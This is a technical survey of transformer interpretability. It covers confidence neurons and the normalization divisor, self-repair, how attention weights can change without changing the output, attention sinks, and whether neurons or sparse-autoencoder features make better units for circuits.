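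Trained models contain neurons like this, called confidence neurons or entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes a group in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Their output weights are unusually large and lie almost entirely in about a dozen directions (out of 768) that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Replacing the activations of 100 randomly chosen neurons with their averages changed the loss by about the same amount whether the divisor was recomputed or held fixed. For six confidence neurons, the two results differed substantially, and in some cases holding the divisor fixed removed most of the measured effect. Similar neurons exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA2-7B.

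In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found the same mechanism among sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing one feature that lies largely in the nearly ignored directions greatly changed the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities. The effect was much smaller when they froze the normalization scale. Some other features in those directions hardly affected entropy, so a feature's direction is not enough to identify its role.

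Baroni and colleagues located the same three confidence neurons in each version of GPT-2 medium. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages raised the loss in the original model, had a much weaker effect in the fine-tuned control, and had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. A neuron that can act only through LayerNorm's divisor can have no effect once that divisor is constant. But the control shows that ordinary fine-tuning weakens these neurons even when LayerNorm is kept.

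The models without LayerNorm are also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The idle confidence neurons may explain part of this, though Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes. Kanavalau and colleagues identify a plausible one. Without the final normalization, once the correct token has the highest logit, training can reduce the loss just by lengthening the final vector, which widens every gap between logits. Baroni and colleagues' penalty evens out the scale across tokens, but its target changes with each batch, so it doesn't stop the overall scale from drifting.

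### Repair after ablation

Ablating a head often changes the output less than you would expect from its frozen credit. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it as the change in the correct logit minus the change in the head's own credit. If a head with a credit of 0.5 loses all of it and the logit falls by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many later heads in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA-7B, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original credit.

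The divisor alone can produce the same result, although the name suggests that later components respond to the damage. Suppose b consists of two heads that each write (2, 0) and each have a frozen credit of 0.4. Removing one leaves the stream at (2, 3), with a length of 3.61 and a logit of 0.55. The logit falls by 0.25 instead of 0.4, even though no other component changes its output.

Rushing and Nanda confirmed this in Pythia-160M, whose last attention layer runs in parallel with the last MLP layer, so only the normalization follows it. They took one head in that layer and looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where its credit was highest. The divisor shrank on 90.66 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. It shrank on 98.75 per cent with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

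They put LayerNorm's share at around 30 per cent, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, LayerNorm would account for 0.15 under the first description and 0.09 under the second. Their calculation uses the direct effect and limits each token's share to between 0 and 100 per cent. They present the result as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

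In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues tested whether self-repair in a well-known circuit is mostly an effect of normalization. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and three attention heads contribute most of that name's lead over "John". But ablating all three reduces the average lead on such prompts only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Earlier researchers had traced this self-repair to eight backup heads.

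Gong and colleagues scored each remaining head by how much its ablation effect grew once the three main heads were removed. The score had a 94.1 per cent chance of ranking a known backup above another head, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best of the standard scores computed on the intact model. When they repeated the test with every normalization divisor fixed at its value in the intact model, this rose to 98.3 per cent. The backups' ablation effects still grew by 81 per cent as much as before, while the average growth for the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling therefore accounts for about a fifth of the backups' measured growth, and most of the rest must come from changes in what the components compute.

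The eight backups are only part of the explanation. After the ablation, their combined credit for the lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, so heads without the "backup" label made up for about as much of the loss as the backups did. Gong and colleagues calculated these credits with the divisor from each run, so part of both increases may come from rescaling.

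### Contributions that cancel

Even with a constant divisor, a large credit isn't always meaningful. Rushing and Nanda describe an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that reads this output and adds −0.7x. With x = 1, direct logit attribution credits them with 1 and −0.7. If we remove the early component, the later one no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3 rather than 1. The difference comes from losing this opposing contribution, although it looks like self-repair.

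Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. Head 2 in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the residual stream through the second layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then write in the opposite direction and together remove about 90.7 per cent of it. When the researchers hid head 2's output from the values these six heads read, 91 per cent of the vector remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12 per cent normally.

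Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts whose likely next words match the direction in which the first head writes. One ends with "either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gives the first head substantial credit for preferring "bottom" to "top". But the credit stayed the same when they replaced the head's input with any of 300 unrelated texts, so the head can't be using the sentence to choose the word. The same replacement strongly changed the credit of four other heads.

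The head writes towards "bottom", so its credit is correct as a term in the sum, but it would be a mistake to infer that the head helps the model choose the word. Janiak and colleagues recommend adding activation patching and using prompts with different correct answers, so that constant contributions average out. Mean ablation should also give this head little credit for its direct contribution, because that contribution barely changes with the input.

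An exact sum can mislead even when no later component erases an earlier one. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer model without normalization. Each logit is exactly the sum of a direct path from the current token and its position, a path through attention and a path through the MLP. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E", but none of the three paths gives "E" its highest score. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, attention "ely" and the MLP "ATION". "E" has the highest total because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

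The strongest direct connection from the last token, "IN", is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues attribute such connections to interference, a side effect of fitting many connections into a stream with only 256 dimensions. They therefore measure how much each connection changes the output probabilities and whether removing it raises the loss. The connection to "utions" changes the output probabilities about a thousand times less than the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking connections by this effect instead of by raw size moves "E" up to second place.

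They also found large terms that cancel in a learned feature that responds to line breaks. Token position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, with a slope of −0.993 between them. Their sum is roughly constant, so position does little to predict when the feature is active, even though the feature's largest positive inputs come from token positions and suggest that it tracks position.

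### Matching the calculation to the question

Frozen credit is the right way to measure which components wrote towards a token on a given run, but it doesn't reliably show what would happen without one of them. Finding that out requires rerunning the model, and even then a small effect can mean either that the component did little or that others made up for its absence. Rushing and Nanda observe that this makes it unclear what a component's "true effect" would be. That effect is well defined only once we specify what replaces the component and what else stays fixed.

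The calculation that Baroni and colleagues used, which recomputes the divisor but keeps the later layers' outputs, falls between frozen credit and a full rerun. It requires only the saved final stream and the component's output, so it takes much less compute than rerunning the model. Comparing it with the frozen credit isolates the effect of the final divisor, and comparing it with a full rerun with the component's output set to zero isolates the response of the later layers. Researchers who report all three numbers can therefore distinguish a confidence neuron from a head whose contribution a later layer erases, although either may show a large gap between its frozen credit and the effect of ablating it.

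## Different attention weights, same attention output

An attention head's credit can be divided further, among the tokens it reads from, in proportion to their attention weights. The head's output is a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, and different weights can give the same sum. If two tokens have the same value vector, weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) produce the same output but assign most of the credit to different tokens.

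Different attention weights can give the same output even when the value vectors differ. Suppose a head's values are single numbers, and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The output is 1 with the weights (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), which put nearly all the attention on the middle token, and also with (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), which put almost none on it.

### Counting the free directions

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when this happens. Let t_j = W_O (W_V x_j + b_V) be the vector a head would write if it attended only to token j, and let T be the matrix with these vectors as its rows. If a is the row of attention weights at one position, the head's output there is aT. Adding ã to the weights leaves the output the same whenever

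ã T = 0

The solutions form the left null space of T. For n tokens, its dimension is n − rank(T). The rank can't exceed d_v, the length of the head's value vectors, so there are at least n − d_v independent ways to change the weights without changing the output.

BERT-base, the text model that Brunner and colleagues studied, has d_v = 64, so for a text of 128 tokens, the attention weights at each position can change in at least 64 independent directions without changing the output. The new weights must also add up to one, which removes one direction and leaves at least n − d_v − 1 = 63. Requiring them to be non-negative doesn't remove any more, because a softmax gives every token some weight and a small enough step in any direction keeps all the weights positive. It does limit the size of the step, so the weights may have little room to change in a head that puts nearly all its weight on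 one token.

The null space belongs to one text, so this freedom is compatible with Wang and Wang's theorem about models that agree on every input.

### Weights that a head can produce

Brunner and colleagues asked which weights would give the same output, but not whether queries and keys could produce them. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that the scores before the softmax are dot products of vectors of length d_k, so the matrix of scores has rank at most d_k. This limit rules out many alternative weights that are valid probabilities.

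They tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, using a one-layer classifier with d_k = 64, which limits the rank of its score matrix to 64. For each review, they built 1,000 random sets of alternative attention weights that satisfied all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Every set required a score matrix of full rank, which exceeds that limit.

They did not calculate how much freedom remains, but one can. With d_k = d_v = 64, the queries and keys for n tokens contain 128n numbers. Of these, 64² only mix the coordinates of queries and keys, and 64 only add the same vector to every key, which raises all the scores in a row equally. Neither affects the weights. Fixing the head's output at all n positions imposes 64n conditions, so the number of free directions is

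128n − 64² − 64 − 64n = 64(n − 65)

compared with n(n − 65) without the rank limit. This assumes more than 65 tokens, independent conditions, and token vectors that are linearly independent, so that some choice of W_Q and W_K yields any desired queries and keys. For 128 tokens the limit cuts the freedom from 8,064 dimensions to 4,032, and for 512 tokens from 228,864 to 28,608.

The count also explains why the experiment's random draws missed the alternatives. There are infinitely many, but they form a family with 4,032 dimensions, which has no volume inside one with 8,064. All the remaining freedom comes from changing the keys. If the keys stay fixed, each query has 64 numbers that must satisfy 64 conditions, which normally leaves no room for small changes.

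Bhardwaj and colleagues also conclude that the weights can still be non-unique, and they suggest shortening the keys. By the same count, keys of length 32 or less would normally leave no way to change the weights without changing the output. With short keys, accuracy on ten classification datasets was about the same as with ordinary attention. They also suggest lengthening the value vectors to 512, which in their classifier removed the null space for texts of up to about 380 tokens.

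### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They project the weights onto the null space of T, subtract the result from the weights, and call what is left effective attention. In the three-token example, every set of weights with an output of 1 has the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). The first token has an effective attention of 0 because its value is zero.

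These numbers don't add up to one, and effective attention weights can also be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

BERT marks the end of each text segment with a separator token, and heads in the middle layers attend heavily to it. In 2019, Clark and colleagues suggested that a head does this when it has nothing useful to add. On the same Wikipedia texts, the peak at the separator disappeared from the effective attention, as did a peak on punctuation in the last layers.

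In one passage, removing the null part also exposed a link between the verb "make" and a pronoun 48 positions away, which referred to the same people as the verb's object. Brunner and colleagues warn against concluding much from a single example.

Effective attention doesn't account for the length of a value vector, only for whether the vector is a combination of the others. For texts of up to 64 tokens, it is normally identical to the raw weights, so a separator with a tiny value vector would keep its full weight.

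Effective attention also depends on where the value bias is stored. If we add 1 to all three values in the example and subtract 1 from the layer's output bias, the layer's output stays the same, but the effective attention becomes (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), so the first token's weight is no longer zero. TransformerLens makes this kind of shift when it moves value biases out of the heads. Using only the part of the null space that keeps the attention weights summing to one would avoid the problem, but Brunner and colleagues found the resulting weights hard to interpret.

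### Multiplying the weight by the length of the vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, dealt with short vectors directly. They measured a token's contribution by the length of the vector it adds to the sum:

‖A_ij t_j‖ = A_ij ‖t_j‖

In BERT-base, the length ‖t_j‖ typically varied by about 22 per cent around a head's average. For the tokens that attract most attention, the length tended to be smaller when the weight was larger. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the token that opens each text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Separators therefore contributed little despite their large weights, which supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion.

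Rarer words also had longer vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length, but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models, used attention to guess which German word corresponded to each English word, and compared the guesses with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent using weights and 25.0 per cent using contributions. A standard alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4 per cent.

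The contribution measure describes the terms a head added up on a particular run, and different terms can give the same output. In the three-token example, the weights (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) give contributions of (0, 0.98, 0.02), and the weights (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) give (0, 0.02, 0.98). The output is 1 in both cases, but the most important token changes from the second to the third. Moving the value bias also changes the contributions, because it changes the length of every value vector.

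### Attention sinks

BERT's separators were an early example of what researchers now call attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever the text is about. The first token is often a sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink by the mismatch between the attention it receives and the information it carries.

A head's attention weights must add up to one, and a sink gives the head somewhere to put them. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) trained language models with 124 million parameters and found that the first token's value vectors were on average 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. In variants with a built-in way for a head to abstain, the first token's value vectors kept an ordinary length.

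*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a real case of different weights with the same output. In the models studied, which answer questions about images, a few image tokens often receive much of the attention. The keys of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the language model's own sink. The researchers edited the keys to remove this resemblance, without changing the queries or values.

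In the four models that had such sinks and used full attention throughout, most of the attention went back to the language model's sink. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the probabilities for the first answer token barely changed. At the layer where the image sinks were strongest, they had received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but contributed only 3 to 16 per cent of the length of the attention output. Their value vectors were small and pointed in the same direction as that of the language model's sink, so the edit mostly moved attention between tokens with similar values, as in the example of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

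The edit changed the attention maps much more than the answers. The most-attended image token never lay on the object in question before the edit, but did in 16 to 72 per cent of images afterwards, depending on the model. This matters for software that uses the map to decide where to zoom in. With Qwen3-VL-8B, crops chosen from the raw map missed the object 78 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the edited map.

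Gemma-4 was an exception. Its image sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and editing their keys changed its predictions substantially. Most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens and can't reach the language model's sink, so image tokens appear to serve as sinks instead.

### Small contributions that still matter

A small value vector doesn't make a sink irrelevant. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to the calculation. If o_i is the output at position i, token j receives

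c_ij = A_ij (o_i · t_j) / ‖o_i‖²

These credits add up to one, and a token has negative credit if its contribution opposes the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 45 per cent of the variance in credit for ordinary tokens but only 8 per cent for the first token.

The first token's value vector also pointed slightly away from the others, with an average cosine of about −0.2, so it can cancel part of their contribution to the output. Suppose the other tokens all have a value of 1 and the sink has −0.2. If the sink's weight is α, the output is 1 − 1.2α, which reaches zero at α = 0.83. With a sink value of zero, it would reach zero only at α = 1. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the sink's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's prediction error rose steadily. They changed 29 layers at once, so the effect in any single head may be small.

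A sink's attention weight can matter even when its value is exactly zero. Suppose a sink has a value of 0 and a weight of 0.9, and another token has a value of 1 and a weight of 0.1. The output is 0.1. Replacing the sink's value with zero changes nothing, but preventing the head from attending to the sink gives the other token a weight of 1 and raises the output to 1.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues found this difference in image models (*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, 2026). When a sink's value was very small, setting it to zero hardly affected the final representations, while removing attention to the sink disrupted them much more. Other sinks had values of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector at every position. Setting those values to zero had a large effect, but replacing them with the sink's values from another image had a much smaller one. Such a sink works much like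 a bias, and an attention map doesn't distinguish it from a sink that adds almost nothing.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights are a poor guide to why a model makes a prediction, partly because very different weights can often give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this depends on what counts as an explanation, and that the alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate was mostly about older text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, so the experiments don't carry over directly to transformers. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), theory had not settled the debate. Part of the disagreement goes away if one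 separates what an attention head did from what the prediction required, since the weights can accurately record what the head did even if the prediction didn't require those particular weights.

### Which claims about a head survive

The table shows which quantities change when different attention weights give the same output on one text, and which change when a value bias moves into the layer's bias. Rescaling a head's value and output matrices changes none of them.

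| Quantity | Fixed by the head's output? | Unchanged by moving a value bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the head | Yes | No, it shifts by a constant |
| Attention weights | No | Yes |
| Effective attention | Yes | No |
| Weight times vector length | No | No |
| Contribution weight c_ij | No | No |

Saying that a head attends to separators describes its attention weights. This is true in every equivalent version of the model, but it doesn't imply that separators supply information. If we say instead that a head raises the probability of a French word, we are describing its output, and that would still be true if different weights had produced the same vector.

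To support the claim that a head copies a name from earlier in the sentence, we need evidence that the head attends to the name and that the vector it takes from there favours that name in the output. One test is to replace the value vector at that position with the one for a different name while holding the attention weights fixed. If the head copies names, its output should then favour the new name.

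## Neurons or learned features as the units of a circuit

The size of a behaviour's circuit depends on which units a researcher counts. Suppose a behaviour uses a single neuron, which writes (1, 1, 1, 1) to a stream with four coordinates. Counting neurons gives a circuit of one unit, but counting the coordinates of the layer's output gives four, because the neuron writes equally to all of them. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a single neuron could look like a circuit of thousands of units.

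Circuits built from "neurons" looked far larger than circuits built from learned features. Many researchers thought this was because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions for them. Sparse autoencoders became the standard tool for separating those concepts.

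### An approximation with an error term

For an activation vector h, an SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of the decoder matrix W_dec is that feature's direction. The nonlinear function σ makes every entry zero or positive. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while forcing most entries of z to zero, either by penalising their size or by keeping only the K largest (a TopK SAE).

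Replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ changes the model, unlike folding or rotation. The two differ by an error e, so that h = ĥ + e, and this error can matter more than its size suggests. Suppose h = (3, 4), and the SAE represents it with one feature along (0.8, 0.6) whose activation is 4.8. The reconstruction is then (3.84, 2.88) and the error is (−0.84, 1.12), which has only about 8 per cent of the squared length of h. But if the next part of the model takes the dot product of its input with (−3, 4), the result is 7 for h, 0 for the reconstruction and 7 for the error.

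Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model's residual stream usually made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit of features through several layers takes several SAEs, which can make the predictions even worse. Keeping the reconstruction error e as an extra node avoids this problem, but then part of the circuit is an unexplained vector.

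### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the candidate units on a standard benchmark of subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The benchmark has four sentence templates and pairs each prompt that has a singular subject with one that has a plural subject. For each template, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 others to test it.

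They ranked the units by an attribution score, kept the top k, and applied mean ablation to the rest. If m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

[m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where m(nothing) is the value with every unit ablated. If the three values are 3.6 for the circuit, 4 for the full model and 0 for nothing, the faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness is the same fraction when one ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

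Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, before W_out multiplies them. With the model, prompts and attribution method unchanged, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller and closed much of the gap to SAE features. The same change reduced circuit size by a similar amount in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

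The remaining gap came from the attribution method. The benchmark's usual method, integrated gradients, multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the paired prompts by a gradient averaged over several steps from one value to the other. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which uses a single gradient:

score(v) = Δv · ∂m/∂v

When computing this gradient, RelP holds fixed the normalization divisors, the attention weights and part of each neuron's nonlinearity. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron once for each token position where the circuit uses it, were nearly perfectly faithful and complete. This made them about as sparse as the SAE circuits. RelP also improved the circuits built from output coordinates, but it helped SAE features on MLP outputs only slightly and those on the residual stream not at all. Integrated gradients had therefore put neurons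 at a disadvantage compared with learned features.

RelP also uses a convention to divide credit between factors. Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If these are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its gradient and adding the results gives 2×3 + 3×2 = 12, twice the actual product, so RelP halves the sum. Giving all the credit to one factor would also total 6, but it would assign that credit to different earlier neurons.

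RelP's advantage may also be limited to small units. On a different benchmark of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers, RelP and a simpler gradient method both had an average score of 0.08 for Llama 3.1.

The "as sparse as SAEs" comparison covers only SAEs that reconstruct MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream. None reconstructs the MLP activations that gave the small neuron circuits, and an SAE trained on those activations might give even smaller circuits.

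Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit and found 257 others with high scores for the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

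The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model using learned features. The 23 neurons were a hand-picked tenth of the circuit, which makes the match less striking. In most of the 50 questions, changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state. This result is harder to explain by selection.

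### What the nonlinearity fixes

The factor of 100 makes sense because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive inputs of 3 and −4, and the function is the rectifier max(0, z), which gives activations of (3, 0). If we first rotate the inputs, using the rotation from the first section, they become (−1.4, −4.8), and the rectifier turns both into zero. Rotating back gives (0, 0) instead of (3, 0), so the rotation has changed what the layer computes. No nonlinear function acts on the separate coordinates of the layer's output, and these have only the mild alignment that Adam gives the residual stream.

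Learned features don't need special axes. If we rotate the residual stream by R, we can keep the same feature activations by replacing W_enc with W_enc Rᵀ and W_dec with R W_dec, and rotating b_dec by R. This is an advantage in the residual stream, which has no neurons to use as units.

The nonlinearity does leave some freedom in the neurons of most recent models, which are gated. A SwiGLU neuron, the kind in Llama and Qwen, adds this vector to the stream:

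f(x) = Swish(w_gate · x) (w_up · x) w_down, with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that flipping the signs of both w_up and w_down leaves the neuron's behaviour the same. The algebra allows any nonzero number c:

Swish(w_gate · x) (c w_up · x) (w_down / c) = f(x)

Suppose the gate value w_gate · x is 2 and the up value w_up · x is −3. Swish(2) is 1.76, so the activation is −5.28. Setting c = −1 flips the signs of both w_up and w_down. The activation becomes 5.28, but the neuron still adds the same vector, so the activation's sign is a convention.

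The sign of the gate value matters, because reversing w_gate would nearly switch this neuron off: Swish(−2) is −0.24. According to *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025), some neurons in several families of language models use these small negative values to distinguish grammatical patterns.

| Unit | Changes that preserve the function |
|---|---|
| Coordinate of the residual stream (RMSNorm, scales folded) | Any rotation, applied throughout the model |
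| Neuron with a GELU function, as in GPT-2 | Reordering |
| Neuron with a rectifier | Reordering, positive rescaling |
| SwiGLU neuron | Reordering, rescaling by any nonzero number |

In later work, *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a tool for browsing gated neurons that sorts activations by the signs of the gate and up values. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B writes along the direction for the word "again". Its gate and up weights are similar, so they expected the two values to usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive. Instead, 67.7 per cent of activations combined a positive gate value with a negative up value.

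Flipping the signs of w_up and w_down would make those activations positive. But the gate and up weights would then point in nearly opposite directions, so one would expect mostly negative activations. The result is therefore just as surprising under either sign convention.

The neuron's link to "again" was clearest when both values were negative, which happened 17.34 per cent of the time. A list of the neuron's strongest positive activations would not have shown this link.

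The cosine between w_up and w_down avoids the problem because it keeps its sign when both vectors flip. It indicates whether a neuron tends to strengthen or weaken the direction it reads. In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, its median was positive in early layers and negative in the last ones. The cosine between w_gate and w_down changes sign under the same flip, so they use only its absolute value.

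Rescaling neurons also leaves Arora and colleagues' circuits unchanged. It multiplies Δv by c and divides the gradient by c, so the attribution score stays the same, and replacing an activation with its average has the same effect on the model at any scale. Comparisons of raw activations between neurons do depend on c, and a large c can make any active neuron look like the strongest in its layer. Multiplying each activation by the length of w_down removes this dependence.

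### The scale of a learned feature

Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that SAEs with a rectifier have a similar freedom, which standard training removes. Multiplying a feature's encoder weights and bias by a positive number s, and dividing its decoder column by s, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For example, if a feature has an activation of 5 and a decoder column of length 1, setting s = 0.1 changes the activation to 0.5 and the length to 10.

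Without a further rule, this rescaling would make any penalty on activation size ineffective, because training could cut the penalty tenfold, as in the example, without making the representation any sparser. The standard recipe therefore fixes every decoder column at length 1. A feature's activation then equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, so one can compare activations across features. The sign is fixed too, because activations can't be negative.

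One could apply the same rule to gated neurons by rescaling each w_down to length 1, but one would still have to choose its sign. The scale of neurons can also affect methods that learn features from them. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) learned sparse combinations of neurons that are active together, and these steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than SAE features. A method that fits neuron activations by squared error gives more weight to neurons with large activations, so rescaling some neurons beforehand could change the combinations it learns.

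### The case for neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are understandable enough to use without a learned dictionary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Flipping a neuron's sign swaps which pole is called positive but doesn't change these percentages.

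In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. This figure and the 90 per cent figure come from different models and criteria, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons have become. Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call them unrelated.

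Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs (the experts). Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations on each run raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When it predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, its predictions undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

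Random text is an easy contrast because most of it is unrelated to a given neuron. The 73 per cent figure is better evidence because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses.

Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by their outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but has a single function when described by its output, which is to promote "John". Using the Jacobian lens to read neurons' outputs, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

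This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the negative of its stored output vector. An analyst who looked only at the stored vector would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen for their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

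### Objections to the neuron basis

When Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model, they left out an expert that is active for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included that expert and found that, under the same rule, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. When all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 per cent to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent.

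inneratom-ai then applied the limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models (those without experts), from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3.

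These totals are compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons. Keeping a model's loss low on ordinary text requires preserving its predictions for every kind of next word, whereas the circuits only had to preserve the difference between two verb forms. Arora and colleagues also used mean ablation, while the sparsity tests used zero ablation, which removes more. The result of a test that ranks neurons by raw activation also depends partly on the scale that training happened to give each neuron.

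Expert neurons may also look unusually selective because routing sends each expert only certain tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not test the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that descriptions are most useful when they predict behaviour on unfamiliar text. The post suggests testing them on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and on patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. A neuron could have one job on ordinary web text and another on inputs like these.

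There is also older evidence against using neurons as the units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in the image classifier AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata attributes results of this kind to the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, another early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary architectural improvements that left the model size and training data unchanged.

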